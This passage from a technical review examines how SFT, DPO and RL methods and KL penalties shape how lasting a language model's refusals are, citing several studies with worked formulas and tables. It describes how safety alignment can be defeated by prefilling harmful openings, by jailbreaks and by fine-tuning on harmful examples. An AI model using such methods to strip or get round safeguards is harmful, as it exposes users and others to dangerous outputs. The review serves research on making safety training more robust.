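These arguments mostly concern single updates. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They treated the finished model's answers to held-out prompts as the endpoint of training. For earlier versions of the model, they calculated whether the part of the update that raises answers and the part that lowers them each moved the model towards or away from those final answers.

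With DPO, the result depended on the prompts. On prompts like the training data, raising preferred answers had most of the effect. On a different set of prompts, raising preferred answers had the larger effect early in training. Later, pushing down rejected answers moved the model towards its final answers, and raising preferred answers opposed that change. Both seemed useful throughout, since the model's answers got worse without the pushing down early in training or without the raising late in training.

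This may be one reason negative gradients help on unfamiliar prompts, and so perhaps on new jailbreaks. But the researchers trained for general helpfulness, and the method measures only whether an update led towards the final answers, not whether those answers were good.

With PPO and GRPO, which use the model's own fresh answers, the negative half of the update consistently moved the model away from its final answers and roughly cancelled the positive half. The researchers think the negative half keeps the model exploring instead of settling on the first answers that earn a high reward. Some of this effect may come from how RL assigns weights, because on fresh samples, changing the baseline moves weight between the two halves without changing the average update. Each half's contribution therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

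### The missing safety experiment

None of these studies independently varies who wrote the answers and whether training includes negative examples in safety training, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for forgetting. *More is Less* varies who wrote the answers, but every model in it trains with DPO, which always uses negative examples.

The missing experiment would start four copies of one model on the same harmful prompts:

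| | Raise refusals only | Also push down harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside answers | SFT on another model's refusals | The same, plus that model's harmful answers as negatives |
| Own answers, sampled afresh | SFT on the model's own refusals | The same, plus its own harmful answers as negatives |

One judge would have to label all the answers, so that a refusal never ends up among the negatives. Within each row, the refusals and harmful answers would come from the same model, so the copy being trained couldn't use the easiest shortcut, which is to tell them apart by the style of the model that wrote them. The starting model would need to refuse some of the time, or the bottom row would have no refusals to raise. A fifth copy, trained on outside refusals with its own harmful answers as negatives, would test whether mismatched pairs still do badly when the labels are right.

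## Staying close to the starting model

Many RL recipes include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. RL models tend to stay close to their starting point even without this penalty, so it may not be the reason they keep their refusals. Staying close seems to help a model keep refusals it already has while it learns something else. For models still learning to refuse, however, a weaker penalty produced safer models in the few experiments that varied it.

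### Three meanings of KL

Researchers use "KL" for at least three things. The first is the *penalty* in the training objective. The second is the *realized KL*, which is how far a model has moved from its starting point, usually measured on prompts from the new task. It can be measured for SFT models too. The third is the *direction* of the divergence that training minimises, which is forward for SFT and reverse for RL with a penalty. The direction alone doesn't determine how far the model moves.

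Researchers also use "forward" and "reverse" for the distance from the starting model. The penalty puts the trained model first, but Shenfeld and colleagues' main measure, which they call forward, puts the starting model first. The two orders can give very different numbers. Suppose training raises a model's refusal rate on some request from 20% to 99.9%. The divergence is 1.6 with the trained model first and 5.0 with the starting model first. At a refusal rate of 99.99%, the first figure is still 1.6 but the second is 6.9, because compliance was common in the starting model and has almost disappeared.

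### The best model under a penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side moves the reward inside the logarithm. To turn the denominator into a probability distribution, divide it by its sum $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

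The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, the objective is highest at $\pi^*$. This is the starting distribution with each answer reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Chen and colleagues use this identity to describe RL as minimising the reverse KL divergence.

Take a model that refuses a request 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else. The best refusal rate is

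$$\frac{0.2\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.2\,e^{1/\beta}+0.8}$$

With $\beta=1$ this is about 0.40, so a model that followed the objective perfectly would still comply more often than not. With $\beta=0.05$, the weight on refusals is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and only one answer in 120 million would not be a refusal. The table shows how the optimum depends on the starting point.

| Starting refusal rate | Best rate, $\beta=1$ | Best rate, $\beta=0.2$ | Best rate, $\beta=0.05$ |
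|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | nearly 100% |
| One in a billion | about 0% | about 0% | 33% |

RL may never get close to these optima when refusals are rare, since it can reward only refusals that the model actually writes.

When the reward doesn't distinguish between answers, the reweighting has no effect and $\pi^*$ equals the starting model. If the reward depends only on maths, models that start out refusing 98% and 2% of harmful requests would still refuse 98% and 2% at the optimum. The KL penalty therefore protects refusals in an aligned model, but it also limits how much safety training can change an unsafe one.

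An experiment outside safety shows both sides of this trade-off. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue and on programming. With a fixed KL penalty, the model soon stopped moving away from its starting point and its reward levelled off. Without a constraint, the reward rose, then suddenly dropped as the outputs collapsed. Rewards were highest when the reference model lightly corrected the current model's answers and the current model trained on the corrections. That model moved steadily further from its starting point without collapsing, so distance alone didn't cause the collapse.

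### Distance and forgetting

In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiments, models trained on their own answers stayed closer to their starting point and forgot less. To test whether the distance explains the forgetting, the researchers built a toy task small enough to run each method hundreds of times.

Researchers gave a small network the task of answering a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as a chatbot can word a good answer in many ways. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. In this further training, RL rewarded any digit of the right parity, while SFT used fixed labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

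When they plotted forgetting against the realized KL on the digit task, the runs from RL and from two different SFT labellings fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity for 52% to 55%. Putting the trained model first in the divergence, as in the usual penalty, lowered the $R^2$ only to 0.93. The fit was looser in their language models ($R^2=0.71$).

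This correlation could arise because a third factor causes both the movement and the forgetting, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They worked out which distribution of correct labels would require the smallest move, which amounts to taking the starting network's own answers and removing the wrong ones. A network trained with SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained with RL. In another run, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. At least in the toy task, forgetting depended more on what the model learned to output than on the training algorithm.

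### Why RL stays close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. It describes RL as two alternating steps:

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q\,\in\,P^*}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,\Pi}\text{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

$P^*$ is the set of distributions that give only correct answers, and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the model can represent. In the first step, training discards the current model's wrong answers, which leaves the nearest all-correct distribution. In the second, it fits the model to what remains. Repeating the two steps leads to

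$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi}\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

which is the perfect model closest to the start, $\pi_0$. If the model can represent any distribution, this is simply the start with its wrong answers removed, and the penalised optimum $\pi^*$ approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. So in the ideal case a very weak penalty and no penalty lead to the same place, which fits the finding that GRPO forgot about equally little in most settings with and without its penalty.

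The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite, that the model comes from an exponential family whose members give every answer some probability, and that this family contains a model that is always right. The last two conditions conflict if read strictly, because a model that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong. The result can therefore hold only as a limit. The fitting step also has to be exact, or its errors have to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally aren't exponential families of the kind the proof needs.

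The condition on the fitting step matters more than it may seem, because a policy-gradient update goes only a little way towards the fit before the model samples again. Suppose a model gives a polite refusal 15% of the time and a blunt one 5% of the time, and otherwise complies. The closest model that always refuses keeps the ratio of three to one. But the average update changes each logit by the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward:

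$$0.15\times0.8=0.12,\qquad 0.05\times0.8=0.04,\qquad 0.8\times(-0.2)=-0.16$$

The logit for the polite refusal rises three times as fast as the logit for the blunt one. If training continues in small steps until the model refuses 99% of the time, about 97% of its refusals are polite, up from 75%.

RL therefore favours the good answers that a model already gives most often. The result is usually near the solution closest to the starting model, though not exactly there. With the trained model first, the KL divergence from the starting model is 1.9 for a model that always gives the polite refusal, and at least 1.6 for any model that always refuses. It would be 6.9 if SFT taught the model to give only a written refusal that it used to produce once in a thousand tries.

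### Where the law breaks down

Chen and colleagues checked the relationship in their two smallest models. They estimated the KL divergence, with the starting model as the first argument, from 100 test examples per task. Each cell below gives the realized KL, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and task | SFT, own answers written once | SFT, a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
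|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge questions | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge questions | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

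GRPO moved the model least and caused the least forgetting in every row. Between the two kinds of SFT, though, the one that moved the model further caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. GRPO moved Llama by 70.6 on arithmetic without hurting its performance on other tasks, while SFT moved Qwen by only 3.0 on knowledge questions and lowered its performance on other tasks by 14 points. Over the whole table, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. Pooling tasks probably lowers it, since divergences add up over tokens and some tasks need longer answers. Even so, the realized KL separates RL from SFT much better than it ranks SFT runs by forgetting.

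SFT on Llama's own correct answers gave a realized KL of 39.3 on knowledge questions, nearly ten times GRPO's. The toy experiment suggests it should have been much smaller, because keeping a model's correct answers and discarding the rest gives samples from the closest possible target. A likely reason for the large KL is that the model trained repeatedly on at most five stored answers per prompt, so it could learn those particular texts instead of the distribution that produced them. The toy network had only ten digits to choose from, so it could learn the whole distribution. Lee and colleagues' argument for training on a model's own refusals has the same gap, because it is about how close the target is and not where training ends up.

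### Refusals after maths training

None of this measures refusals directly, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, does. It looks at RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or a piece of code works.

Their theory starts from the same reweighted optimum. They group answers into reasoning paths, each with a fixed chance of success $g$ and a fixed chance of being safe $s$. Writing $w=e^{g/\beta}$ for the weight on a path, the change in the safety rate between the starting model and the optimum is

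$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both terms calculated under the starting model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and so is the change. Otherwise, the change is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

That worst-case bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, the starting model succeeds with probability $q$, and the penalty is weak. The optimum then uses only successful paths, and the bound is $\sqrt{1/q-1}$. For $q=0.9$, it allows the safety rate to change by up to 33 percentage points. At $q=0.5$ or below, it allows any change. The theory also treats each prompt separately. Harmful requests don't appear in maths training, so the danger is that weights changed for maths also affect refusals, which the formulas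 don't account for.

The experiments test models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training. Averaged over the RL models, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. For two SFT models, it rose by 24.8 points. But much of the RL improvement came from maths models that initially answered most harmful requests, while a chat model that started out much safer got somewhat worse. The table shows results for that chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the largest set of requests and two maths tests.

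| Version | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| RL | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| SFT, OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| SFT, s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The RL model stayed much safer than the SFT models but learned far less maths. Other groups had trained the SFT models on different data, with long worked solutions. A fair test would compare the models at the same level of maths ability, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with chemistry.

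The KL penalty can't explain much of the gap either. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. Even at 0.001, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty sets no practical limit. If the RL models stayed close to the starting model, something other than the penalty kept them there.

### Preparing refusals for later fine-tuning

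Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, use KL to make refusals more durable. Since developers can't control what happens to a released model, they train it to keep a high reward even after it moves. Their method, FRPO, optimises the reward of the worst model $Q$ within a certain distance $\rho$:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_x[\text{KL}(Q\|\pi_\theta)]\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

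The inner problem has a solution much like the penalised optimum, but with the sign reversed. The worst nearby model reweights each answer by $e^{-r/\lambda}$, which favours the bad ones. Substituting this in replaces the average reward with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

A smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger distance, and as $\lambda$ grows the method turns back into GRPO.

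Suppose refusals earn 1 and harmful answers 0. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% refusal rate raises the average reward, which GRPO maximizes, only from 0.99 to 0.999. With $\lambda=0.2$, the FRPO reward rises from 0.82 to 0.97. FRPO gives rare harmful answers far more weight than GRPO does because a small shift in the model could make them common.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Qwen model with each method on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They adjusted $\beta$ so that all the models ended at about the same distance from the reference, a KL of about 0.1 per token. The two methods gave similar safety scores straight after training.

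Then they fine-tuned the models on general instructions or on grade-school maths. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals in both cases, and on maths the gap was larger for Mistral. The FRPO models also learned the new task just as well. After the maths training, Mistral scored 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings, FRPO also kept more of the safety reward. When the later training was itself RL for helpfulness, a smaller $\lambda$ preserved more safety but slightly reduced helpfulness.

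FRPO also helped preserve mathematical ability during later training on code. Qwen models trained on maths with GRPO and with FRPO both scored 73.0% on MATH500. After SFT on programming, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the best FRPO model scored 64.5%, while their scores on the programming test were nearly equal.

Both methods use the model's own answers, and the researchers matched the realized KL, so neither factor can explain the gap. The methods differ in how heavily they weight bad answers, which makes this some of the better evidence that negative weights can affect durability. But because the later datasets were all harmless in intent, the results concern accidental damage, not deliberate attempts to remove refusals.

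During the later fine-tuning, safety scores again fell as the models' KL divergence from their safety-trained starting points increased. The scores of larger models fell less. At a divergence of around 0.3 per token, helpfulness collapsed too.

### Weaker penalties in safety training

Very few safety experiments vary only the KL coefficient $\beta$, but Sabbaghi and colleagues did so in an ablation while training models to refuse. Within the range that left helpfulness intact, models trained with a smaller $\beta$ had a larger realized KL and kept more of their safety reward after later fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a strong KL penalty leaves too little room to find a solution that can withstand later changes. So moving further from the starting model while learning to refuse made refusals more durable, even though moving further afterwards wore them away. The ablation used FRPO,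 so the gain in durability may not hold for ordinary GRPO.

The other test concerns jailbreaks. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, noticed that aligned chat models are more certain of their next token when they refuse than when they write something harmful. They used this certainty as the reward in GRPO, on 15,000 prompts with no safety labels. When they lowered the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 and then to 0.001, the share of jailbreak attempts the model withstood rose from 93.6% to 98.3% and then to 99.1%. General ability was best at $\beta=0.005$.

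In that study, the KL penalty hindered training even though the starting models already refused most attacks, which is when the penalty ought to do the least harm. The penalty conflicted with the reward, which favoured refusing more often than the reference model did. The reward has a weakness, since a model that confidently refused harmless requests would earn it too.

*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for a preference-training method, in which a Mistral model did best on safety with a low $\beta$ of 0.01. But as with the two DPO runs of Zhang and colleagues, a lower $\beta$ in this kind of loss also makes rejected answers even less likely, so the weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model may not be the cause.

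These experiments don't include SFT, but they make it unlikely that the KL penalty explains RL's advantage over SFT. If the penalty made RL models resist jailbreaks, weakening it tenfold should have made the attacks succeed more often. A small penalty may still be worth keeping for stability, since training without any constraint collapsed in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

### Which tokens change

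Two models can be equally far from their start and differ in which tokens have changed. The divergence for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their untuned base models at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) describes the same pattern, and the OPSA experiments found that a refusing teacher and an untrained student also differ most at the start.

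Changing a few tokens can be enough to make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned how a refusal continues, so safety training only needs to make the opening likely. Training that does only this leaves the model vulnerable if an attacker supplies a different opening. As the researchers made the chat models begin with more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from almost none to more than half.

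SFT can stop at this shallow solution because written refusals contain no bad openings to recover from. RL can stop there too, because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely samples other openings. If it starts with "Sure, here" once in 10,000 answers, what it writes after that opening can change the average reward by at most 0.0001.

The penalty neither causes this problem nor prevents it. Suppose the starting model opens with "Sure, here" 80% of the time and, after that opening, turns back to a refusal once in a thousand tries. Teaching the trained model to turn back 99% of the time would add less than 0.001 to the usual penalty, because the trained model so rarely produces that opening. The same change would add about 3.7 if the starting model came first in the KL divergence. A developer can therefore make refusals much deeper while barely raising the usual penalty,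 but has to supply the harmful openings, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Deeper changes seem to help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of a harmful answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Models trained in stages also resisted forced openings better.

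Later fine-tuning also does the most damage at the early tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. The researchers then designed a fine-tuning objective that limits how much those probabilities can change, and the model's refusals survived fine-tuning better with it. Someone who downloads a model can ignore such a limit, but a company that fine-tunes its own models for customers could impose it.
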